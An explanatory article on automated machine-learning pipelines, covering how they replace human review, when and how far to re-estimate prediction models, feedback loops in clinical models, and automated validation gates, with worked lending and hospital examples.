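# Automated machine-learning pipelines and the loss of human review in model deployment

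## How an automated model pipeline works and which human checks it replaces

A machine-learning pipeline is a chain of programs that takes in data, fits a prediction model to it, tests the model and puts it into service. Banks use prediction models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to estimate whether a patient will get worse, and child-protection agencies to estimate whether a child is in danger. Many organisations still use the older method, in which people take each new model through these steps by hand and somebody has to look at the work before it goes further. A pipeline can run the same steps every week, every day or every few minutes, without anyone's approval unless its builders require it.

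A prediction model is at bottom a formula. It turns facts about a case whose outcome nobody yet knows into a number, usually a probability. One common kind, logistic regression, multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …  risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the facts (income, missed payments, age of the account) and the b's are the model's parameters, also called coefficients. Fitting the model means finding the b's that best match past cases with known outcomes. Suppose an applicant's other facts put the risk of default at 5%, and the coefficient for a missed payment in the past year is 0.7. A missed payment then multiplies the odds of default by e^0.7, or about two, and the risk rises to roughly 9.6%. Many models have thousands or millions of parameters that a person could not read this way, but fitting means the same thing for them. Re-estimation,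 which engineers call retraining, means fitting the parameters again on newer data. Each round produces a new version, which consists of the fitted model and the data, code and settings used to produce it.

A hypothetical lender scores 10,000 loan applications a week and approves 6,000. About 5% of approved borrowers default within 12 months, or about 300 from each week's lending. The lender's analysts used to refit the model twice a year, so each version scored about 260,000 applications and the analysts had months to study it before it was replaced. Now a pipeline refits and releases the model every week, and each version scores only 10,000 applications. The outcome delay, which is the time between a prediction and the event that shows whether it was right, can last a year for these loans. The pipeline will therefore have released about fifty more versions before the lender knows how one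 week's loans turned out.

### From raw records to a live prediction

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to machine-learning operations (keeping models running in daily service), divides the work into eight steps, which a team can do by hand or automate with a pipeline. The first is data extraction, in which the lender joins old application forms, credit-bureau files and its own repayment records so that each row describes one loan. In data analysis, an analyst checks which columns the data has, what values they take and what looks strange. In data preparation, the analyst cleans the records, converts them into inputs the model can use and splits them into a training set for fitting, a validation set for comparing settings and a test set that stays untouched until the end. Model training then fits models to the training set, usually with several algorithms and many settings.

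Evaluation means running the fitted model on the test set and measuring how well it does. One common measure is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Another measure is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% have the outcome. A model can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated. For example, if a lender's model doubled every predicted risk, the ranking of applicants and the AUC would not change, but the lender would reject some people it should accept.

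Validation is the decision whether the new version is good enough to use, which usually means better than a baseline such as the version already in service. The next step is serving, or release. A cautious team begins with a shadow run, in which the new version scores live cases but nobody uses its predictions, or with a canary release, in which it serves a small share of live cases before serving all of them. If the new version performs poorly, the team can return to an earlier one, which is called a rollback. The last step is monitoring, mainly for drift, which is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that makes a model less accurate. Staff who work with the predictions can also override the model by acting against a prediction or by no longer using the model.

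Before a version moves on from any of these steps, an organisation can require a person to review and approve it (a human checkpoint) or require it to pass an automated test (a gate).

### Google's three levels of automation

Google Cloud grades organisations by how much of this work is automated. At level 0, all of it is manual. Data scientists run each script, carry the result to the next step and hand the finished model, as a file, to the engineers who will serve it. The guide assumes that such a team manages a few models, releases a new version only a couple of times a year and doesn't actively monitor the model once it is live. The lender used to work this way.

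At level 1 the team deploys the whole pipeline that produces models, instead of a single model. The pipeline then runs automatically, on a schedule or when a signal triggers it, and keeps producing new versions. This step matters most for human review, because versions can now move forward without anyone's attention unless the team deliberately adds it. At level 0 a person had to move each version forward, so every release got some attention, however poor.

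Google Cloud therefore requires automated checks of both data and model at this level. If the data arrives in an unexpected format, the pipeline should stop so that the data scientists can investigate. If the format is right but the statistics have shifted, Google Cloud advises retraining the model, because the world has presumably changed. Retraining makes sense when borrowers have changed but much less sense when one branch has stopped sending its records, and the two can look alike in a table of summary statistics.

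Level 2 automates the building and release of the pipeline. When a data scientist changes the code, an automated system builds the new pipeline, tests its parts and moves it towards service. Software agents built on language models can now propose such changes too, but *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 agents and found that most neglected deployment and monitoring. At Level 2, Google Cloud still has people analyse the data before a new round of experiments, analyse the model, and move a new pipeline into production by hand after several successful runs in a pre-production environment. These are mostly checks on a new design. When an unchanged pipeline later produces a new model version, nobody reviews it in this way unless the organisation arranges it.

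Most organisations are far from level 2. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez et al., 2024) surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries, and more than 70% of those who answered the question on MLOps said their organisation had no such practices. Google is at the other extreme. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao et al., 2021) examined the records of 3,000 Google pipelines, which trained over 450,000 models in four months. The average pipeline updated its models seven times a day, but a few very busy pipelines raised that average, and most trained about one model a day. Only one training run in four ended in a release.

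Only about half of those pipelines contained the standard data and model validation steps, which block a release when something is wrong. Some of the others may have had custom checks, and the models served products such as advertising, maps and video recommendation, where a brief failure does less harm than it would in a hospital. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that teams that remove human review replace it with an automated check.

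### Why organisations automate

The case for automation is strong, and it should be compared with human review as it was actually done. Models become less accurate as their data ages. The lender's old model, fitted in January to loans made earlier, was still scoring applicants in June. A team that refits its model twice a year can do little about a decline that begins soon after a refit. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners, 70% of whom had run into problems with live systems. Declining model performance was prominent among those problems.

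People also make mistakes when they move data and models by hand. ISG Research's *the spreadsheet and the whale* (2013) quotes JPMorgan's internal inquiry into its large trading losses of 2012. The bank calculated its value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose, in spreadsheets, using a manual process that its own model reviewers called "error prone". Staff copied and pasted data into the spreadsheets without enough quality control. A pipeline removes this manual copying, although the bank's model did not use machine learning. The case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on human sign-off, because a risk committee had approved the new model, which went on to underestimate the risk.

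When a pipeline automates a check that a manual team never did, no human review is lost. This often applies to monitoring. Kalinowski and colleagues estimate that organisations monitor fewer than 40% of their models in production, and the most common survey answer was less than a fifth. The survey does not show that automation would have fixed this, since a firm without a pipeline may also lack the staff and money for monitoring.

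Online advice from practitioners recommends automated pipelines far more often than human approval of models. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (Amou Najafabadi, Haug and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 blog posts, guides and similar web sources. Of these, 53 urged readers to set up mature automated build-and-release pipelines, nine recommended automatic rollback, and six recommended that a person approve a model before it goes into production. These counts are weak evidence of what firms do, because they reflect only what people write about, and engineers may take approval for granted or see it as another department's job. Some of the sources also accept that a manual process is enough where models rarely change.

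In practice, firms seem to automate only part of the pipeline. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers responsible for live models. The researchers had expected evaluation and release to be largely automated. Retraining ran automatically, at intervals from an hour to several months, but the engineers still read the metrics themselves and supervised each version's promotion from one release stage to the next.

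### What the person at the checkpoint noticed

A reviewer who works through a model by hand does the check listed in the procedure and also notices other things along the way. The table follows Google Cloud's steps, with analysis and preparation combined in one row. The entries in the third column are illustrative because no procedure lists them.

| Checkpoint | What the person formally checked | What they might notice incidentally | What replaces them |
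|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | All sources arrived and cover the right dates | A clinic or branch has sent nothing | Tests of columns, permitted values and blanks |
| Analysis and preparation | Missing values, outliers, coding of each field | The form changed, so an old answer now means something else | Comparison with the statistics of earlier data |
| Fitting | The program ran with sensible settings | An odd coefficient: wrong sign, or a sudden jump | Fixed settings, or an automatic search for the best |
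| Evaluation | Accuracy on held-back cases | The worst errors have something in common | A script that computes a fixed list of measures |
| Validation | The new version beats the old one | The model answers a different question from its users' | A gate that compares two numbers |
| Release | The version works with the live software | A new loan product starts next week | Canary release and automatic rollback |
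| Monitoring | A periodic report on accuracy | Loan officers have stopped trusting the scores | Automatic alerts |

The second column is easy to automate because it is already written down, and a program will do it more reliably than a tired analyst. The third column is harder to automate. One engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues described finding only 40 American states in data that should have covered 50. Once somebody notices a problem like that, a test for it takes a few minutes to write, and several of the interviewees did turn past failures into new test data. A pipeline's checks can therefore come to cover past failures well, provided that people keep finding the problems that existing checks miss.

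*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes the best-known example of an odd coefficient, in a model of pneumonia deaths where having asthma lowers the predicted risk. This is probably because pneumonia patients with asthma get care sooner and get more of it. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might send home the asthmatic patients whom prompt care had been saving. A gate that tests accuracy on past records would pass this model, because the asthmatic patients in those records did survive more often. Noticing the problem requires a person who knows that asthma is dangerous.

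It is less clear what that person should do next. Researchers who found the pattern in 2015 changed the asthma coefficient by hand, and later writers described the case as one of an algorithm that lacked context. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) disputes this account. The original 1997 model predicted death among patients who received the usual hospital care, and its predictions were sound. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care, and editing one coefficient does not make the model predict that. The odd coefficient was useful because it gave people a reason to ask what the model was for.

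*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) turned this kind of noticing into a procedure. Clinicians estimated the risk of patient groups defined by learned rules, and the researchers compared the clinicians' ranking with the death rates in the data. The clinicians expected more deaths in some groups with reduced consciousness than the records showed. Breathing tubes were a possible explanation. Among patients with very low consciousness scores, 19% of those with a tube died, compared with 28% of those without. A second disagreement, about blood oxygen, led the researchers to another problem in the data.

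None of these cases gives a rate, and reviewers surely let many odd coefficients pass. The closest figure comes from factory control. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) reports that when the pipeline had no separate gate for operators' trust, operators rejected 23% of the control policies that had passed on accuracy. The operators may not have been right each time, since people also reject what is merely unfamiliar, and the figure comes from the system's own developers.

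### What a person still approves

An organisation that automates still has to decide what, if anything, a person approves. It can require a person to approve every model version, only exceptions, or only the pipeline itself.

*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a pipeline for a computer security advice tool in which four stages run automatically, but a person must approve every version before it reaches users. For the lender, this arrangement would mean 52 decisions a year instead of two. If a proper review takes an analyst five working days, the yearly total rises from 10 days to 260, which is one person's full-time work. More probably, the review shrinks to an hour spent on a page of metrics that the gates have already tested. Approval also covers only what the person saw. While the security tool's developers were taking measurements, an automatic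 migration of model files changed the parameters behind two arms of their experiment without any action by an operator.

When people approve only exceptions, the pipeline releases versions by itself and alerts a person when a gate stops one. Google Cloud's rule for data in an unexpected format works this way. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, describe a more elaborate form, in which engineers translate legal and safety requirements into rules that a program can check, and the pipeline blocks any version that breaks one. Many of the 44 studies they reviewed propose such designs, but fewer test them in realistic conditions. With this approach, reviewers can spend their limited time where something seems wrong. But the pipeline will release a version with good accuracy and a strange asthma coefficient unless someone has thought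 to write a rule that catches it. False alarms are also a problem. One engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and reported typically ignoring most of them.

When only the pipeline needs approval, a person examines its code, data sources and gates before it goes into service and whenever they change, but nobody examines the model versions it produces. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a proposal for scoring small businesses in Malaysia from their bank statements, closely resembles the example of the invented lender. Its pipeline re-estimates the model on a schedule, perhaps yearly, or after an alert, and compares the result with the version in service. If the new version performs better, the pipeline registers it and starts a canary release. The published description mentions no human approval in this process. The lender's analysts could review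 such a pipeline twice a year, as often as they once reviewed the model, but they would have to work out which bad versions its selection rule might let through before those versions exist.

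## Deciding when to re-estimate a model and how much of it to change

When an analyst refits a model by hand, somebody has first decided that the model needs it, usually because something has changed, such as defaults rising or the lender starting to lend to students. A pipeline instead needs a written rule that specifies what starts a re-estimation (the trigger) and how many of the model's parameters it may change.

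### What starts a re-estimation

There are five common triggers, and a pipeline can combine them.

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's request | Anything somebody notices, including events that no data reflect yet | A slow decline that nobody is looking for | Staff time, and long gaps when staff or money is short |
| A schedule | Nothing: it fires whether or not anything has changed | Changes between two dates | Computing, and many versions that hardly differ |
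| Arrival of new data | That enough new cases with known outcomes have come in | Errors and gaps in those cases | Computing, and a flood of versions in busy periods |
| Fall in measured performance | Errors that show up in known outcomes | Errors whose outcomes are still unknown | Constant monitoring, and the harm done during the outcome delay |
| Shift in inputs | New kinds of applicant, or a broken data feed | A changed link between inputs and outcomes when the inputs look the same | False alarms, because many shifts do no harm |

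Asking for a model to be re-estimated takes little effort, but years can pass before anyone does it. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying after heart surgery. Patients' outcomes improved quickly and the model soon went out of date, but its successor did not appear until 13 years after the original. By contrast, QRISK, which estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke, is updated every year.

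EuroSCORE seems closer to normal practice in medicine. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, searched the literature from 2010 to the start of 2024 and found 56 models in clinical use. Developers had updated seven, or 13%. Four of the updates were recalibrations, two removed variables, and one publication did not explain its method. The true share may be higher, since most of these publications describe how a hospital introduced a model, and a later update might never reach a journal. Still, developers had checked calibration when building only 32% of the models, so most had no published baseline for measuring a decline.

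A model updated on schedule can still be out of date. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year window of data, the fitted model matches the middle of the window, so it is two and a half years behind on its first day in service. The lender has a similar problem even if it re-estimates every week, because it waits a year to learn each outcome. For the same reason, a trigger based on performance would reflect decisions the lender made a year earlier. A trigger based on inputs could fire within days of a change in who applies, but the lender would not yet know whether the new applicants repay.

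### How much of the model to change

Re-estimating a model need not change every parameter. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers offering guidance, which commonly recommend recalibration, revision and extension. Recalibration adjusts the predictions as a whole, revision re-estimates the effect of each variable, and extension adds new variables. These methods range from changing one number to building what is nearly a new model.

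Let z be the score that the existing model gives a case before the last step of the logistic formula turns it into a risk. The smallest update adds a constant to every score, which amounts to changing the intercept, b₀:

z_new = a + z

The program chooses the value of *a* that makes the average predicted risk equal the rate observed in the new cases. This is enough when the outcome has become more common or less common for everybody and the variables still matter as much as before.

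Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) describe such a case in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*. Doctors had built a model on 409 men with prostate cancer to predict whether the cancer was indolent, meaning unlikely to do serious harm. The cancer was indolent in 20% of those men, but in 49% of 278 men whose cancer was found by a Rotterdam screening programme, and for this second group the model's predictions were far too low. The fitted correction, a = 2.58, is added to each man's score z, the logarithm of his odds. If the old model gave a man a 20% chance of indolent cancer, his odds are 0.25 and z is −1.39. His new score is −1.39 + 2.58 = 1.19, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.19)), or about 77%. A man at 5% moves to 41%. The correction does not change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays at 0.75.

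The next rung also multiplies the score by a slope:

z_new = a + b × z

If b is above 1, the old model's predictions were too moderate, and if it is below 1, they were too extreme. Vergouwe and colleagues applied a model of death after brain injury to 822 European patients and found a slope (b) of 1.25. Their published coefficients imply an intercept (a) of about 0.13. With these values, a predicted 10% risk of death falls to 7%, and a predicted 60% risk rises to 65%.

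The third option is to refit all the coefficients, which carries a risk that the smaller updates largely avoid. With many parameters and few cases, the program also fits chance patterns in the sample, which is called overfitting. When Vergouwe and colleagues refitted the prostate model on the 278 men, the coefficient for the main tumour grade in the biopsy went from −0.30 to 0.37. Other things being equal, a worse-looking tumour would now raise the predicted probability of harmless disease. The coefficient for the second grade went from −0.05 to −1.74. After correction for overfitting, the refitted model had a calibration slope of 0.86, so its predictions for new patients would be too extreme. A urologist comparing the two sets of coefficients would probably have questioned the changed sign.

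In the most extensive kind of update, the team adds variables or changes the type of model. QRISK3, for example, added variables to those in QRISK2. Data on new variables are often scarce because older records lack them. *Improving prediction models with new markers* (Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst, 2016) compared ways of adding a variable and found that methods which re-estimated many coefficients overfitted. Combining the old and new data and filling in the missing values statistically consistently worked well.

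### Letting a statistical test choose the update

An analyst who knows the data can choose a rung by judgement. Vergouwe and colleagues propose a closed testing procedure for making the choice by rule, so that a larger update has to earn its place. The user first picks an error rate, usually 5%. The program then fits all the candidate updates to the new cases and compares the full refit with each simpler model in turn:

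1. It compares the full refit with the original model. If the refit is not significantly better, the original stays.
2. Otherwise it compares the full refit with the version that has only a new intercept. If the refit is not significantly better, the new intercept is enough.
3. Otherwise it compares the full refit with the version that has a new intercept and slope. If the refit is still significantly better, it becomes the new model. If not, the new intercept and slope are enough.

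Each comparison is a likelihood-ratio test. It takes twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits the new cases, and compares the result with what would be expected by chance given the number of extra parameters. For a model with p coefficients besides the intercept, the number of extra parameters is p + 1 in the first test, p in the second and p − 1 in the third. The tests follow a fixed order because testing every update separately against the original would raise the chance of changing a model unnecessarily. In simulations, the procedure made an unnecessary change in 5% to 8% of samples, with the higher rates in small samples.

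For the prostate model, the first test was highly significant (a statistic of 326 on 8 parameters) but the second was not (7.3 on 7, p = 0.40), so the procedure kept the old coefficients and changed only the intercept. It selected the full refit for the brain-injury model, although in smaller samples of the same patients it mostly selected recalibration or no change. It also selected the full refit for a model of serious infection in 2,019 children with fever, but this raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.77.

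*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* tested the closed testing procedure over 24 quarterly rounds. It left the model unchanged in 12 rounds, changed only the intercept in three, changed the intercept and slope in four, and refitted the whole model in five. Always refitting would have re-estimated 15 parameters every round. When each round's data also included the previous quarter, the procedure left the model unchanged in 16 rounds and never refitted it fully.

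The procedure suits a pipeline well because it needs no judgement once somebody has set the error rate. It works less well when the pipeline runs very often. If the lender ran it every week on fresh data, a 5% error rate would produce two or three updates a year even if nothing had changed. With tens of thousands of loans in each test, differences too small to matter would also become statistically significant, and the procedure would tend to refit everything. It does not cover new variables, and it assumes that the new cases are a fair sample of the people the model will score.

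### A COVID-19 model that updates itself

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) combined a performance trigger with the ladder of updates. The study used records of 34,912 COVID-19 patients from 12 hospitals in the New York area. The model used a few facts known at admission to predict whether a patient would survive 28 days. The researchers fitted it to 7,346 patients from the first weeks of the pandemic and tracked its performance on 25,677 later ones, up to April 2022. Treatments, vaccines and virus variants changed in that time, and survival rose from 77% in the early group to 89% in the later one.

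Without updates, the model still ranked patients almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.77. But its calibration was much worse, with the average gap between predicted and observed survival growing from about 5 percentage points to 12. Monitoring only the AUC would have given little sign of this problem. Across a wide range of decision thresholds, doctors would have done worse by using the model than by applying the best single policy to every patient.

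The updating rule checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, moving forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the model whenever the calibration gap exceeded 3 points. It used only patients admitted at least 28 days earlier, because a hospital would have known their outcomes by then. Ignoring this delay made the results too optimistic. Changing only the intercept cut the average gap to 2.1 points, changing the intercept and slope cut it to 1.6, and refitting all the coefficients cut it to 1.4. A more complex model built from decision trees did no better than the simple ones. Levy and colleagues chose to update the intercept and slope in their main model, since that update needs fewer patients and keeps the same variables.

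Most of the improvement therefore came from changing one number, the intercept. This helps human review, because a doctor can check a change in the intercept in minutes and ask whether it fits what staff are seeing on the wards. The result may not hold in every setting, because the main change in these data was a general rise in patient survival, which is the kind of change a new intercept corrects. The test also used recorded data, whereas Levy and colleagues propose automatic updating in live use. They recommend that a clinician or a developer, ideally both, review the updates from time to time.

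### Refitting without asking why the model got worse

A performance trigger fires whether conditions have really changed, as in the COVID-19 data, or the records are wrong. Suppose the lender's recorded default rate falls from 5% to 3% only because the collections office in one region has stopped sending its files. The pipeline lowers the intercept by about 0.5, as it would if fewer borrowers were defaulting. It then approves people who will not repay, and the new version looks well calibrated because the test data have the same gap.

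In *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, a 2021 post from the Software Engineering Institute, a US defence-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, Brower-Sinning criticises standard pipelines for refitting the old model to new data without any information about why it was performing poorly. According to the post, these pipelines treat the new data just like the original data, keep the original settings and have no reasoned way of combining old cases with new ones. A data scientist who retrains a model by hand first compares the development data with the live data, looks for the groups in which the model did badly and considers the consequences of the errors, and only then selects the data for refitting.

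The institute planned to automate those first steps and either pass the findings to a person or feed them into the retraining. It also planned to compare the program's recommendations with a data scientist's. The post gives no results, and the planned tests used simple data about colours and pictures of clothing. An automated comparison of datasets could well have found the missing region in the lender's files. It would have been less likely to discover that the collections office had changed its software, which a person could have learned by phoning the office.

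### When the model changes its own training data

A model's use can distort the data later used to re-estimate it. Imagine that a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would die under ordinary care. Doctors act on the warnings and save 10 of them. The records now show 40 deaths among 100 patients with this pattern of test results, so the re-estimated model gives the pattern a 40% risk. That is accurate for patients whose doctors have been warned, but without a warning the risk is still 50%. If the lower score puts similar patients below the warning threshold, their doctors will no longer receive the kind of warning that prevented those 10 deaths.

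Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with records of 130,000 patients from two large hospital systems. In the first experiment, they divided the records of intensive-care patients into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, and simulated its use in the next. They changed a chosen share of correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if the warning had worked, and then retrained the model. To represent neglect caused by the model, they also changed the outcomes to deaths for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive.

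Even when warnings prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The results varied widely from period to period, so the average over all the retrainings, a fall in specificity from 0.60 to 0.48, is probably a better guide. In the version that the team later published, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023).

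The second experiment is more worrying for anyone who reviews models one at a time. Vaid and colleagues first simulated a model that predicts kidney injury, which often comes before death in intensive care, and then trained a new model of death on the resulting records. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. If the kidney model's warnings worked half the time, 185 deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. The team building the second model could do everything correctly without knowing that the first had altered its data. The third experiment had two models in use at once. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, which made the other model's prediction out of date. According to ACP Internist, each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

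Feedback can also run in the opposite direction, when a model's mistaken predictions come true. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The next training set then contains one more death that seems to confirm the model. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care records, relabelling survivors as deaths wherever the model had wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it. The false-positive rate, the share of survivors predicted to die, started at 20% and kept rising through 50 updates. The AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order.

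Without feedback, a model that the researchers updated every year clearly outperformed one trained only on data from 1996 and 1997, but with feedback the older model did better. Adjusting the model only to the latest batch did the most damage. Refitting it to all the data since the beginning did much less, because the older records diluted the false ones. Doctors who doubted the model slowed the decline considerably. The worst results depend on an extreme assumption, since few hospitals would withdraw treatment every time because of a model's prediction, and a wrongly treated patient would not always die.

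*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reviews both kinds of loop. Its example of a self-fulfilling loop concerns ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model, their predicted survival falls to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital's records cannot show this because none of them receive it.

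In the other kind of loop, according to the review, the models whose warnings lead to the most effective treatments can look the least accurate, because the treatments prevent the predicted deaths. A performance trigger would then fire because the warnings had worked, and the pipeline would refit the model in a way that weakened them.

The lender has a version of this problem because it learns about repayment only from the 6,000 applicants a week it approves, not from the 4,000 it rejects. Suppose it has been rejecting nearly everyone with a missed payment, apart from a few whom a loan officer knew to have a steady job. Those few repay as reliably as other borrowers, so at the next re-estimation the coefficient for a missed payment shrinks from 0.7 towards zero. The new version then begins to approve people with missed payments and no steady job, and the losses take about a year to show.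 If the lender had rejected the whole group, it would have had no evidence of whether the rejections were right. Adam and colleagues describe a similar result from predictive policing. In a 2018 analysis, Ensign and colleagues assumed that a police force sends officers wherever it has discovered crime, and found that if two areas differ even slightly, all the officers eventually go to one of them.

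### Remedies for feedback and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is to record what people did with each prediction. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, an article from the hospital system where most of Vaid's team worked, stresses the need to track the patients whom predictions have affected. A pipeline can then add a variable that marks the patients whose doctors acted on a warning, or leave those patients out of the training data. Vaid and colleagues tried both methods. Neither restored the lost specificity in the retraining experiment, and neither made a noticeable difference in the kidney model experiment once doctors acted on many warnings. Leaving patients out also removes many of the sickest, whose data the model needs most. Someone also has to record whether a doctor gave a drug because of the warning or would have given it anyway.

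A second remedy is to withhold the model from some cases, so that it can't affect their outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign wards or hospitals to use the model or go without it. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. In some settings, withholding the model would also be unethical. Adam and colleagues doubt that doctors would accept a model that made partly random recommendations, since two similar patients might get different advice.

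The idea is easier to accept for a lender than for a hospital, where some patients may die if warnings are withheld from a random group. If the lender approved a random 1% of the applicants it would otherwise reject, it would make 40 extra loans a week. If 15% of those borrowers defaulted, it would add six bad loans to the 300 it already expects from each week's lending. After a year it would have made about 2,000 of these extra loans, and their results could show whether its rejections were justified.

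The third remedy is to use a causal model to estimate what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment, such as the risk of death with the machine and the risk without it. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. Doctors needed the same kind of estimate from the pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective. With this approach, a treatment that changes the outcome no longer looks like a prediction error. But the method works best with data from randomised trials, which are scarce. With ordinary records, analysts have to assume that they have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. No gate can test that assumption from the records alone, so people who know how the ward chooses treatments have to judge it, and reassess it when those practices change.

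## Testing a new version without a human reviewer

An analyst deciding whether a newly trained candidate should replace the version in service would look through the data, compare the two versions' errors and try the candidate in the live software. An automated pipeline instead runs a series of checks, called gates, each of which reduces part of that work to a yes-or-no question.

### The gates in order

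The first gate checks the format of the data before training begins. Engineers write a schema that lists the columns the data must contain, the type of each and the values it may take. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes checks of this kind at Google, where a rule might forbid a negative age. Google Cloud's rule of stopping the pipeline for an unexpected format covers missing columns, extra columns and unexpected values. The gate works well for errors the engineers thought to forbid, such as an income of −1, but it accepts an income in the wrong currency because that is still a positive number.

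The second gate compares the values in the new data with those in earlier data. For example, it might flag today's share of blank entries in a column if it lies more than three standard deviations from the average daily share over the past seven days. If that average is 2% and the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, the gate flags any share above 3.5% or below 0.5%.

After training, the third gate runs the candidate on a test set and compares its accuracy with that of the version in service. Under Google Cloud's rule, the candidate must do better. But if the gate only compares the two accuracies, a candidate exactly as good as the current version will pass about half the time by luck. A statistical test can reduce that chance to a level the team chooses, such as 5%, but more test cases are then needed to detect a real improvement.

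A model can perform well on average but badly for one group, so the fourth gate repeats the comparison for parts of the population, such as regions or age groups. Suppose the lender approves 240 students a week, and the candidate predicts that 5% of them will default when the true rate is 10%. The lender would see about 312 defaults across all 6,000 loans instead of the predicted 300, which is well within normal variation. It would see 24 defaults among the students instead of the predicted 12, and a gate that tested students separately would probably catch the error. But the gate tests only the groups on its list, and a longer list produces more false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a sound candidate has a 64% chance of failing at least one test.

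The last gate checks that the candidate works with the live software. A team can save 1,000 old applications, score them once with the training code and once through the live service, and require the scores to match. This would catch live software that sends income in pounds to a model trained on income in thousands of pounds. This gate is probably the most dependable of the five, because the team knows the right answer in advance. A version that passes all five may still have to pass a canary release before it serves everyone.

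### How a pipeline learns a broken data feed

The second gate is a weak point because Google Cloud's response to a large shift in values is to retrain the model. Suppose the lender's connection to the credit bureau was overloaded for several weeks last year, and lookups timed out for half of all borrowers. For each of them, the software recorded one missed payment as a precaution. Those loans now have 12-month outcomes, and the pipeline retrains the model on them. The share of borrowers recorded with a missed payment has jumped from 10% to 55%. Every entry is still a 0 or a 1, so the data pass the format gate. The values gate detects a large shift, but under Google Cloud's rule that is a reason to go ahead with retraining.

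Of the borrowers now recorded with a missed payment, only 18% really had one. If their other data put their risk of default at 5%, the group's default rate is about 5.8%, and the coefficient for a missed payment falls from 0.7 to about 0.16. The accuracy gate doesn't catch this, because the test set comes from the same weeks. The candidate predicts better on those loans than the version in service, because the latter gives too much weight to a column that is now mostly noise.

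But an engineer fixed the connection months ago. From its first day in service, the candidate puts the risk for applicants who have truly missed a payment at about 5.8% instead of 9.6%, and the losses will take a year to appear. Comparing the training data with this week's applications, where the share is back at 10%, would have revealed the fault.

The problem is familiar at Meta, where pipelines retrain models every few hours or days. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Facebook app release with broken sound. Audio variables become corrupted, and models retrained on them adapt to the corruption. When engineers repair the app, accuracy drops again. Repairs often take longer than the interval between retrainings, and the held-back test cases probably contain the same corruption, so the retrained model passes the test.

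Such faults are hard to detect at that scale because the data have tens of thousands of columns, and at almost any time a few of them are wrong, often harmlessly. Meta first encouraged its engineers to set an alert for any column whose share of filled-in values dropped by more than 30%. The alerts produced so many false alarms that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. Blocking every doubtful version is also a poor solution, because it leaves an ageing model in service.

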